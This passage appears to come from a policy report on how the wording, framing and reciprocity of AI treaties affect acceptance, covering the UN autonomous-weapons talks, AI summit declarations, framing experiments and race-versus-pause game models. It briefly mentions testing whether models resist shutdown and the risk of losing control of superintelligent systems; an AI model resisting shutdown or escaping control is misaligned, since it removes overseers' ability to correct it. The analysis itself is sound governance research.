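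If an AI agreement required reporting of training runs "intended" to produce dangerous capabilities, whether a run had to be reported would depend on motive. Requiring reports for all runs above a stated amount of computation would avoid this, although the rule would also cover many harmless runs.

Two governments can also use the same word without noticing that they mean different things by it. Chinese policy documents often call for technology that is "secure and controllable". In AI safety research, a controllable system is one that its operators can correct or shut down. In Chinese technology policy, the phrase has also meant control by the state and independence from foreign suppliers. China's 2015 National Security Law uses it for core information technology. That year, China's banking regulator suspended rules requiring banks to buy "secure and controllable" equipment after foreign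 companies complained that the rules would exclude them. Translation adds to the confusion because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security.

Suppose a treaty required each party to keep its advanced AI "secure and controllable". One government might comply by testing whether its models resist shutdown, and another by replacing foreign chips and checking that chatbots repeat official positions. Both could report full compliance, but neither would have learned much about the other's most dangerous systems.

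### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Negotiators have argued longest over soft words in the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework convention with five protocols on particular weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one government can block any result.

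In 2023 the parties mandated a group of experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". A Dutch disarmament diplomat called this "a carefully crafted formula" in remarks published by the country's foreign ministry. The wording let supporters work on what a treaty would contain while opponents could say they had not agreed to one.

The experts finished in September 2026 by making the text weaker and vaguer. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on cuts to widely supported provisions. The final version drops references to predictability, reliability and ethics, and covers only the laws of war instead of all international law. The two governments also forced out a requirement for humans to review targets selected by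 AI, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026).

The blurring is clearest in the experts' definition. Earlier drafts described a weapon with "functionally integrated" components, while the agreed version describes "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The group's chair said the new phrase had the same meaning and avoided terms that delegations might understand differently. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari doubts that the meaning is the same. The old phrase covered only parts that a weapon needs in order to work. The new one might also cover a distant sensor or a data-analysis program that could feed into an attack, and governments might then have to review such equipment as if it were part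 of a weapon. Sari expects the unresolved questions to return in any later negotiation.

Definitions also determine how much a state gives up by accepting a binding rule. China told the UN experts in 2018 that its idea of an unacceptable autonomous weapon included one that nobody could stop once it had started. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so a government could accept a binding ban on it and give up almost nothing.

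Meanwhile, support for a treaty was growing. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in a UN General Assembly committee in October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations. When the CCW parties met in Geneva in November for a review conference, seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed negotiating a set of rules. Halfway through the week, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to a count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, a group that campaigns for a treaty.

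Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the drafts almost hour by hour. The commentary is partisan, since Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the successive wordings show clearly what the majority conceded.

| When | Proposed task | What states would have agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | Treaty talks with a deadline |
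| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" | Treaty talks, largely to restate existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | Talks on a text that would be only partly binding |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Talks on limits, with their legal force undecided |
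| Saturday, 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Work on a text with its content and legal force undecided |

The parties adopted the last version, and so decided neither for nor against a binding instrument. They have two years to develop a text, and the expert group will recommend what its legal status should be. It could still become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement" and told reporters that a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, described the result to the Associated Press as "pushing the can down the road for two more years" (*Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

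Russia refused the 2:00 draft even though the majority had already given up its demand for a binding text. According to Løvold, Russia objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The second objection seems odd, because "prohibitions or restrictions" appears in the full title of the convention, to which Russia belongs. But the phrase was the only indication of what the instrument must contain, so removing it changed the substance.

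The retreat from "negotiate" to "elaborate" conceded far less than the earlier retreat from "protocol" to "instrument". UN bodies have used "elaborate" for treaty negotiations before. In 2019 the General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored resolution that set up a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty.

Russia held up the conference until the early morning over a verb. Its delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had given it no authority to agree to negotiations of any kind. If that was true, a near-synonym let the diplomats agree without breaking their instructions, and wording alone helped to produce consent. Other delegates suspected that the Russians were using the instructions as a bargaining tactic. The two edits were made together, so we can't tell from the drafts whether the new verb would have been enough by itself.

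Russia and the United States did not oppose every compromise equally. According to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of a report in The Guardian, diplomats told the newspaper that Russia had obstructed the talks in bad faith, while the Americans had looked for a text that everyone could accept. China was among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one. These differences hardly mattered under a consensus rule, because states could agree only to what the most reluctant party would accept.

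### Who signs texts that bind no one

In Geneva, states reached unanimity only by softening the wording. But soft wording is not generally enough to secure agreement. The main multilateral texts on AI since 2023 show that governments do not consistently sign declarations, even when those declarations have no legal force.

| Text | Legally binding? | Signatories | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
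| Call to Action on military AI, The Hague, 2023 | No | More than 50 countries | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | No | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | Yes | Nine countries and the EU on the opening day | Yes | No |
| Blueprint for Action on military AI, Seoul, 2024 | No | More than 60 countries | Yes | No |
| Paris AI summit statement, 2025 | No | About 60 | No | Yes |
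| Pathways to Action on military AI, A Coruña, 2026 | No | 45 countries | No | No |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | No | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund | Yes | Yes |

The totals are not strictly comparable because hosts invited different numbers of governments. Britain invited a small group to Bletchley, and all of them signed. China took no part in negotiating the Council of Europe convention, so its absence isn't a refusal. Even so, six of the seven texts are not binding, and the United States and China both signed only three of those six.

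Britain and the United States both declined to sign the Paris statement of February 2025, but for different reasons. The British government said it wanted more content, complaining that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The American government published no detailed objection, but Vice President JD Vance warned in a speech at the summit that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative sector", according to Mint's *US totally rejects global AI governance*. Five months earlier, under Biden, the United States had signed the Council of Europe's binding convention. The change of president predicts the two American decisions much better than the legal force of the texts does.

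A year later, both states that had refused to sign endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. The day before it appeared, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told the same summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The declaration's wording allowed the American delegation to say this and still sign. The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) does not use the words "governance", "risk" or "safety", and it uses "voluntary" ten times. Governments "take note" of most of the initiatives it lists, which acknowledges them without endorsing them. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the declaration. Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine all endorsed it.

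The Paris and New Delhi statements offer one of the better tests of how wording affects acceptance. Neither had legal force. The same American administration refused the Paris statement, which promoted international governance of AI, and accepted the New Delhi one, which left out the word "governance". Kratsios had praised the summit series for changing its name from "AI Safety" to "AI Impact" and had attacked "risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity". The Paris statement was entitled "Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet". The vocabulary probably did put Washington off, but the hosts also differed, and Vance had gone to Paris partly to criticise European regulation. Britain's behaviour is harder to explain by wording. It rejected the Paris statement as too vague and then endorsed the vaguer New Delhi one, which suggests that it had other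 reasons for refusing the first.

The United States does not object to declarations as such, and in June 2026 it launched its own, the Declaration on AI Opportunity. When he presented it, the American official Jacob Helberg said governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" instead of restriction, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

The REAIM summits on military AI are the clearest evidence against the idea that softer texts attract more signatories. All three outcome documents were non-binding, but *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singaporean research institute RSIS, shows that support rose in 2024 and fell in 2026. The 2024 document called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The 2026 document omitted both that call and a permanent dialogue, yet fewer governments supported it. Only 35 of the 85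 countries at the 2026 summit in A Coruña signed on the day, and the list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later reached 45.

The reasons delegates gave had little to do with the declaration's text. In Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report, several blamed tension between the United States and its European allies, which had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. In the same report, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear restraining themselves while their adversaries do not. Even a declaration that isn't law can raise that fear, because it gives allies, journalists and a country's own officials a standard to quote later, and a government that expects to break the standard may prefer not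 to sign.

The choice of forum can matter as much as the words. The United States and China affirmed human control over nuclear decisions in Lima in November 2024. But every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a 2025 UN General Assembly resolution about AI and nuclear weapons, according to RSIS. The two texts differed, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the forum. Still, neither text was a treaty, and although both governments had endorsed the principle bilaterally, neither voted for the wider resolution.

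Softer wording therefore predicts signatures poorly. Among the non-binding texts, the number of signatories ranged from 28 countries to 90, and it depended heavily on who was invited, who hosted and who was president of the United States. Soft wording does seem to be a condition for getting the United States and China to sign the same multilateral AI text. The three texts that both signed had no legal force, and the broadest of them, at New Delhi, also had the least content. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and no one has yet asked both governments to accept a binding limit on AI development, so it isn't known whether they would refuse one.

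## What do experiments show about how proposals are judged?

Experiments can isolate the effect of wording, which cannot be done by looking only at which agreements states have signed. Researchers describe the same proposal in two ways and randomly assign each participant to read one description. If enough people take part, a clear difference in how the two groups judge the proposal almost certainly comes from the description. Psychologists and political scientists have used roughly this method to test proposals for arms cuts, peace plans and AI regulation, but the participants were usually members of the public who had nothing at stake.

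### Gains, losses and the disease problem

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read how many people each programme would save, and the other read how many would die.

| Description | Certain programme | Risky programme | Chose the certain programme |
|---|---|---|---|
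| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | One-third chance that 600 are saved, two-thirds chance that nobody is | 72% of 152 |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that 600 do | 22% of 155 |

Both rows describe the same programmes. The certain programme saves 200 of the 600 people, so 400 die, and the risky programme also saves 200 on average. Yet support for the certain programme was 50 percentage points lower when the text counted deaths rather than lives saved. Many Labs, a 2014 project, repeated the problem in 36 samples and also found the effect, though it was about half as large.

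Kahneman and Tversky explained such choices with prospect theory, in which people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, usually what they have now. Each further unit gained or lost matters less than the one before. This makes a sure gain more attractive than a gamble with the same average outcome, and a sure loss less attractive than such a gamble. Losses also count for more than gains of the same size, and Kahneman and Tversky estimated in 1992 that they count roughly twice as much.

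A government that sees a treaty as a loss should therefore be tempted to gamble on racing. Suppose it values its lead in AI at 6 points. A treaty would leave it with 2 for certain, while racing offers a one-third chance of keeping all 6 and a two-thirds chance of losing everything. Both options leave it with 2 points on average. In the 1992 version of the theory, a gain of *x* points has a value of *x* to the power 0.88. If the government counts what it will have, the treaty is worth 1.84 and racing 1.61, so it should sign. If it counts what it will lose from its present 6, the treaty costs 3.39 and racing 3.23, so it should race. (The heavier weight on losses multiplies both costs equally, and the sum leaves out people's tendency to misjudge odds.)

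The options in this example are so close in value that a treaty leaving the government with 2.3 points instead of 2 would be the better choice under either description. The disease problem likewise leaves the most room for framing to affect the choice, because the two programmes are equal on average and readers have little else to base a decision on. Governments, however, seldom choose between equal options.

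Officials also judge a proposal against their own reference points. MIRI's draft treaty presents chip monitoring as a gain, a way to keep using the chips, but a minister whose country uses those chips freely today may still see a new restriction. The gain framing should work better on a government that already expects to lose its access or its lead.

### Who makes the proposal

In 1986 Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues at Stanford University asked American pedestrians about a plan by the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, for drastic cuts in US and Soviet nuclear weapons. The researchers told some pedestrians that the plan was Gorbachev's, and credited it to President Ronald Reagan or unnamed policy analysts for others. When they named Reagan, 90% judged the plan favourable to the United States or even-handed, compared with 80% for the analysts and 44% for Gorbachev. Relative to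 the analysts, naming the adversary's leader lowered the figure by 36 points, while naming Reagan raised it by only 10.

The term reactive devaluation comes from this study. The full paper was still under review at a psychology journal in 1991, and later authors generally cite it as an unpublished manuscript. Most readers know it through summaries such as Ross's *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (1995), so its sampling and exact questions are harder to check than those of a published experiment.

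Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) provide better-documented evidence in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*. They showed Israeli Jews a real peace plan written by the Israeli government. Participants rated it lower when told it was Palestinian than when told it was Israeli. In a second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when they believed it came from the other side. These studies find the same effect as the 1986 survey in a different conflict and with real proposals, though they don't repeat it exactly.

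People may also judge a proposal more harshly when it comes from a domestic opponent. Maoz and colleagues found that Jewish "hawks" considered a plan relatively bad for their own people when they thought a dovish Israeli government had proposed it, while Jewish "doves" did not. This matters for ratification because opposition legislators may distrust a treaty because of the president who negotiated it. In *The Ratification Premium*, a study of American arms control, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz describe the evidence as mixed on whether leaders really act against type, as hawks do when they make peace. The old belief that hawkish leaders find this easier is summed up in the saying that only Richard Nixon could go to China.

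Devaluing a rival's plan is not necessarily a mistake. An American who knew little about missiles could reasonably assume that Gorbachev would not propose cuts that hurt the Soviet Union, so knowing the plan was his gave them some evidence about its terms. A government with its own analysts can examine the terms directly and should need this clue less, although none of these studies tested that. The 1986 question was also about whom the plan favoured, not whether the United States should accept it, and a person can think a deal favours the other side and still want it.

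In a second Stanford study, students were pressing the university to sell its investments in South Africa, then under apartheid. They valued the university's compromise plan more highly while it was hypothetical than after the university announced it. This result is harder to explain by suspicion of the plan's author alone. A rival's concession on AI may likewise seem smaller once it is offered, even to the officials who asked for it.

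Voting at the United Nations suggests that governments, too, pay attention to who is proposing. Peace Research Center Prague's *New article on democracy and state support for arms control* describes research by Risse, who coded 1,178 resolutions and analysed General Assembly votes from 1994 to 2016. Democracies supported limits on conventional weapons regardless of who designed them, but they were more favourable to nuclear proposals from fellow democracies than to those from other states. Because sponsors were not assigned at random, the content of the nuclear resolutions could explain this difference, as democracies may write resolutions that other democracies like.

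The Chinese reply to Amodei's proposed slowdown in September 2026 had the same problem, because the author was American and the plan favoured America. The experiments make it more believable that the author's identity was part of the reason the plan was badly received. They also suggest that a neutral author could avoid much of this effect, since pedestrians responded nearly as well to unnamed analysts as to Reagan. A rival government would have to believe the author was neutral, though, and it may not trust an American research institute as much as the pedestrians trusted anonymous experts.

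### Messages for and against a treaty

Voters rarely read treaties and often rely on what politicians, officials and experts say about them, which political scientists call elite cues. In 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and the US government has campaigned against it ever since. Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022), in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, tested the campaign's arguments on 1,219 Americans. A control group saw no message against the treaty, three other groups each read a different official criticism, and a fifth read about the views of a social group.

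All four messages reduced support for joining. The effect sizes below, in percentage points, come from *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, in which Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023) reran the analysis on the same data and added the breakdown by gender.

| Message | Everyone | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| The treaty has weak verification and enforcement | −19.1 | −21.9 | −17.1 |
| The US needs its weapons against other nuclear powers | −17.0 | −27.6 | −7.5 |
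| Cue about a social group's views | −10.4 | −17.6 | −4.2 |
| The treaty undermines the norms of the existing Non-Proliferation Treaty | −8.4 | −20.0 | +2.9 |

Each group had only about 240 people, so the figures for all participants have a margin of error of roughly nine points either way. The effects of the first two messages are clearly different from zero, while the effect of the last is borderline. Daarstad and colleagues highlight that men became more supportive after reading the last message, but a rise of 2.9 points is well within the margin of error. They found no coding errors that undermined the original conclusions, but their check cannot show whether a new sample would give the same result.

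The treaty's obligations were the same for every respondent, so this experiment separates presentation from content. But it tested arguments about the treaty rather than different ways of drafting it. A person who learns that a treaty has weak verification has learned something about the treaty itself, and may reasonably reconsider. The complaint about verification also had the largest effect of the four, which suggests that leaving inspections out of an AI treaty may not make it more popular.

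None of the messages changed how people felt about nuclear weapons in general very much, so Americans could still dislike the weapons while turning against a treaty to ban them. Polls showing that the public wants limits on AI may be an equally poor guide to its support for a particular treaty after a government has spent months criticising it.

Public opinion on arms control seems especially open to this kind of persuasion. Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Ondřej Rosendorf argue in *Public support for arms control in the third nuclear age* (2025) that most people know little about such a technical subject and judge treaties through a few simple frames. Politicians and experts can then shift opinion by using those frames. The researchers surveyed people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland and ran an experiment on elite cues in the first two countries, according to Peace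 Research Center Prague's *New article on public support for arms control in the third nuclear age*.

The risk of cheating is probably one of the more powerful frames for opposing an agreement. In a five-country survey of 5,002 people, reported in Peace Research Center Prague's *New Report* (2024), almost 90% approved of the idea of a new arms control deal with China. Yet in every country more than a third said the most compelling reason against one was that China would probably cheat. The two results are compatible because respondents were approving of an idea with no terms attached. They do show that an opponent of a US-China agreement on AI would start by arguing that China would cheat.

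*Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues* (Guisinger and Saunders, 2016) found that on some international issues, almost any message shifted American opinion, even one from an unnamed expert or an expert on the other side, while on others people responded only to messages attributed to a political party. AI treaties are new enough that voters may still listen to experts regardless of party, but a partisan ratification fight could change that.

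Two small American experiments tried to increase support for international cooperation on AI, but neither changed attitudes significantly. In the first, a series of questions led 39 participants to consider whom they would trust with sole control of a superintelligent system. Most concluded they would trust nobody. In the second, 40 participants imagined being president and deciding whether to attack China after an AI breakthrough. Among conservatives, 90% authorised the strike, compared with 20% of liberals, yet the two groups' views on cooperation did not differ significantly.

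These results provide very little evidence about whether framing works. With about twenty people in each group, a study can reliably detect only a very large effect, close to a full standard deviation. Ratings also had little room to rise. Participants already gave the statement that no single country should control superintelligent AI an average of more than 6 out of 7, and they rated a joint international project between 5.6 and 6.1. People might agree as readily with the same statement about almost anything else. A better test would ask about a proposal that requires a concession, such as allowing foreign inspectors into American data centres.

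### Legal form and treaty design

The political scientist Geoffrey Wallace tested Abbott and colleagues' three dimensions of legal commitment (obligation, precision and delegation) on the American public in a survey experiment on torture, published in 2013. He varied how the text described international rules against torture. Describing the rules as legally binding had little effect on attitudes, while describing them as precise, or as giving a third party authority over them, had more.

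If Wallace's findings hold for AI, a campaigner would gain little public support by insisting on the word "treaty" and more by stating exactly what is banned and who will check. But Wallace measured whether people approved of torture once rules against it existed, which is closer to compliance with rules than to acceptance of them. Voters who take precise rules more seriously might hesitate to accept them for that reason. Governments also have legal advisers who know what a binding text would require of them, as when the United States objected to one "shall" in the Paris Agreement.

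The largest experiment on AI regulation is by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025, they ran a conjoint experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. This method tests which features people care about by making them choose between complete packages, because people tend to say that everything matters when asked directly.

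Each imaginary proposal had three features. Its purpose was either to protect people from AI harms or to strengthen innovation, its authors were either governments or technology firms, and it applied either nationally or internationally. This gives eight possible proposals. A computer paired these at random, and each respondent judged nine pairs, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Respondents picked one proposal from each pair and rated both on a seven-point scale. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could calculate how often people chose proposals with a given feature. If the feature made no difference, the figure would be 50%.

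A proposal's purpose affected respondents' choices most. They were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal aimed at safety than one aimed at innovation. Their preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as large. The 12-point figure understates the preference for safety because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so respondents could not choose between purposes. When the purposes differed, respondents must have chosen safety roughly 60% of the time.

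Support for international regulation was weaker in the United States and China, the two countries whose consent an AI treaty most needs, than in the other countries surveyed. Americans had no clear preference between national and international regulation, and Chinese respondents preferred national regulation. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international regulation. The Chinese preference for safety was also not statistically significant.

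This supports describing a cap on AI training as a safety measure, at least outside China. But respondents may have been choosing between the rules they imagined rather than between framings, since a regulation meant to protect people would normally contain different rules from one meant to promote innovation. The proposals also didn't mention binding law, inspections, costs or a rival's participation. Lundgren and Tallberg acknowledge that their design omits much of the complexity of real regulation and records opinion at only one moment. Respondents rated even the less popular options above the midpoint of the scale, so a government can't tell from these answers which terms would make its voters reject a treaty.

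### Whether officials respond like the public

Hafner-Burton points out in *Elite Decision-Making and International Law* that researchers mostly study students and the general public because officials are hard to recruit. It is uncertain how far the results apply to the people who negotiate and decide on treaties. Lundgren and Tallberg compared wealthy, highly educated professionals and managers, who resemble officials only in background, with everyone else. The professionals and managers also preferred safety to innovation, but less strongly, and their view of international rules was no different.

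Gain and loss framing seems to affect even experienced politicians. In a 2018 study, Lior Sheffer, Peter Loewen and colleagues tested 440 serving legislators from Belgium, Canada and Israel and found that the way a risky choice was described strongly affected their decisions. The politicians were also more attached than ordinary citizens to whatever option the researchers presented as the status quo. A pause obligation would require governments to depart from the status quo, so this attachment would make them less likely to accept it. However, the legislators answered alone, without the advisers and weeks of argument that precede a real treaty decision.

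Two experiments tested treaty design on American policy elites. For the more detailed one, *No False Promises* (2017), Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor recruited 95 people with an average of 22 years' experience in trade-related fields. They included former members of Congress, senior officials from the Treasury and the US Trade Representative's office, business executives and people from interest groups.

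Each participant read about an imaginary trade agreement and rated how likely they would be to sign it, on a five-point scale with each step covering 20 percentage points. Some read that an independent mechanism would promptly punish any country that broke the rules, while others read that the treaty had no formal way to punish anyone. The researchers then told everyone there was a 50% chance their own country would be unable to comply, and asked again how likely they would be to sign.

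Willingness to sign fell by an average of 0.74 points on the scale, or about 15 percentage points. The fall differed by only about 3 percentage points between treaties that could punish a violator and treaties that could not, and this difference was not statistically significant. Many theories of international institutions predict a steeper fall where punishment is possible. Officials disliked making a promise their country might break even when nobody could formally punish them for it. Hafner-Burton and colleagues suspect that officials were thinking of their country's reputation or of informal retaliation, and found some support for this in the stronger reactions of more patient participants.

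This result suggests that removing penalties from an AI agreement may not be enough to get governments to sign it readily. A government that expects to break a cap on training may refuse the cap even without penalties. Many delegations also turned down the non-binding REAIM declarations. But both versions in the experiment were treaties, so it did not compare binding texts with non-binding ones.

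The design has other weaknesses. With 95 people split between two versions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of enforcement. Everyone received the warning about non-compliance, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the warning from the effect of being asked twice. The researchers also reminded all participants that breaking the agreement could damage their country's credibility, which probably made reputation weigh more in their answers. They recruited participants through professional networks and conferences rather than by random sampling.

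*Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation* (2014), an earlier study from the same group, also examined trade agreements, using 92 policy elites and 509 university students. Participants were more willing to ratify an agreement if it included enforcement. Those who were good at anticipating others' moves in strategic games were especially likely to favour ratification, and this skill had twice the effect of enforcement. The students and the elites showed similar patterns, which gives some support to using students in such experiments.

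The two results are consistent if officials value enforcement mainly for its effect on other countries. An AI treaty with strong verification might then attract a government that fears being cheated, even though that government would also be inspected. But enforcement is easier to accept in trade than in AI. Under the hypothetical trade agreement, a violator lost some trade benefits, while a government that admits AI inspectors may expose trade secrets and military work even if it complies.

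Public opinion may still influence officials. In *Atomic responsiveness*, Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025) asked British members of parliament and American and British government employees to advise their leaders in imaginary nuclear crises. Some read that a large majority of the public supported a nuclear strike (81% in one scenario), while others read that support was low. When Iran had used chemical weapons, high public support made all the groups more willing to endorse a nuclear response. When North Korea had already used a nuclear weapon, high public support influenced only the British government employees. A message that changes voters' minds about an AI treaty might therefore change some officials' advice too, although advising on a strike during a crisis is very different from negotiating a treaty over several years.

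None of these experiments tested the wording of an AI treaty on the people who would negotiate or ratify one. In the AI studies, members of the public answered questions about regulation or cooperation in general. The two studies of American policy elites used trade agreements and varied the enforcement mechanism, which changes the obligation itself. It is therefore unknown whether a Chinese or American negotiator would respond differently to "shall notify" and "is entitled to notice" when the duty is the same.

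## When does reciprocity make an obligation acceptable?

Reciprocity means making one side's obligation depend on, or match, the other side's. It addresses the fear of falling behind, because a limit puts a government at less of a disadvantage if its rival accepts the same one. Governments can also use the word without matching any obligations. In September 2026, Washington and Beijing both based their relationship on "reciprocity", but neither side had a limit on AI for the other to match.

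### How treaties match obligations

Identical duties require every party to do or avoid the same thing. The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty forbids all its parties to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. An equal ceiling sets one maximum for everyone, such as the 1,550 deployed strategic warheads that New START allowed the United States and Russia. A proportional cut reduces each party's starting level by the same percentage. The original Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries to halve their use of certain ozone-destroying chemicals from 1986 levels.

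A state must meet a conditional duty only if, or only as long as, the other side does the same. In June 1963 President John F. Kennedy promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere so long as other states did not. The pledge was political, but the test ban treaty followed within two months.

Most treaties also have an entry-into-force threshold, which sets how many states, or which ones, must ratify before the treaty binds anyone. A government can therefore ratify early without being the only one restrained. The Paris Agreement needed 55 parties that together produced 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The United States and China joined on the same day in September 2016, and the agreement took effect two months later.

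Drafters can set the threshold for a treaty to take effect too high or too low. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests needs ratification by 44 named states. Nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, so the treaty is still not in force thirty years later. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons needed ratification by any fifty states and took effect in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. An AI treaty that took effect only after both the United States and China had ratified it would protect each from being bound alone, but it would also let either block the treaty by delaying ratification.

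Governments can avoid this problem by moving in small steps. One side makes a limited concession, asks the other to match it, and continues only if it does. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service abroad and at sea, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later. The two leaders moved quickly because they had no treaty to negotiate or ratify. However, there were no inspections, and American officials later accused Russia of not completing its part.

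### A two-state example

Suppose states A and B each choose either to restrain their AI development or to race. Each number is the value a government places on the result.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | 1 each |

If neither side can observe the other, A does better by racing, whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B restrains itself, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both restrained themselves. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

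Now suppose that the two have agreed to restrain and A is thinking about cheating. B detects cheating with probability *p*, after which both race and A gets 1. If B doesn't notice, A gets 4. On average, cheating gives A

4(1 − *p*) + 1*p* = 4 − 3*p*.

A gets 3 from keeping the agreement, so A does better by keeping it when 3 is greater than 4 − 3*p*, that is, when *p* is greater than one-third.

If the chance of detection is only 20%, cheating is worth 3.4 and A should cheat. Calling the limit a "safety threshold" instead of a "pause", or adding the word "reciprocal" to the title, doesn't change any number in that calculation, unless a government values the wording itself, perhaps because it confers prestige.

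If inspections or chip monitoring raise *p* from 20% to 50%, the value of cheating falls from 3.4 to 2.5, and A should keep the agreement. If B discovers the cheating so late that A keeps some of its advantage and gets 2 instead of 1, cheating is worth 4 − 2*p*, and *p* must exceed one-half for A to do better by keeping the agreement.

A credible condition can remove the temptation to race alone. If each side can see what the other is doing and will race as soon as the other does, neither can race alone for long, so the remaining choice is between 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. The threat is believable in this example because a state facing a racing rival gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. But a conditional duty still depends on detection, because a clause that frees A from its duty when B cheats gives A little protection if A never finds out.

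States also have less reason to cheat if they believe racing is dangerous. Suppose both governments believe that any race, even by one state, carries a risk of disaster that lowers each state's payoff by *d* points on average. Cheating is then worth 4 − 3*p* − *d*. If *d* is 0.5, a detection rate above one-sixth is enough to deter cheating. If *d* is more than 1, neither state gains by cheating on a rival that restrains, even with no chance of detection.

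But a frightened government still has a reason to race if its rival is racing, because it suffers the danger either way and gets 1 − *d* by racing instead of 0 − *d* by holding back. It needs some assurance that its rival will hold back too. A speech or report that convinced officials of the danger could therefore make a treaty more acceptable, but it would do so by changing their beliefs about AI, not through the wording of the duty.

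### A model of a superintelligence moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) gives a more detailed version of this argument. It models two states that can each pause or race towards superintelligence. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe.

In the model, a state that wins safely gets 1 and its rival gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, in which case both states lose *C*. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, including one of more than 2,700 people in which at least 38% gave catastrophic outcomes at least a 10% chance.

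When the rival is pausing, a state does better by pausing too if

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − *P*)(1 − e^(−*B*)) / (1 − *s*) − 1.

Here *P* is the state's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and *s* is the 85% chance that a racer stays in control. *B*, the boost from racing, is (1 − *s*) divided by the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. For two equal rivals in a winner-takes-all contest with low uncertainty (0.1), *P* is 0.5, *B* is 1.5 and the threshold is about 1.6. A similar formula gives a threshold of about 8.9 for pausing while the rival races.

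| Cost of losing control, if a safe win is worth 1 | What two equal rivals do | Name in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race | Preemption |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other | Trust |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause | Safe Harmony |

Reciprocity is most useful in the middle range, where each government wants to pause if the other does. A treaty that binds both at the same moment could be enough there. Above that range, each would pause anyway. Below it, a promise to pause together would fail unless something else, such as a good chance of detection, made cheating unattractive.

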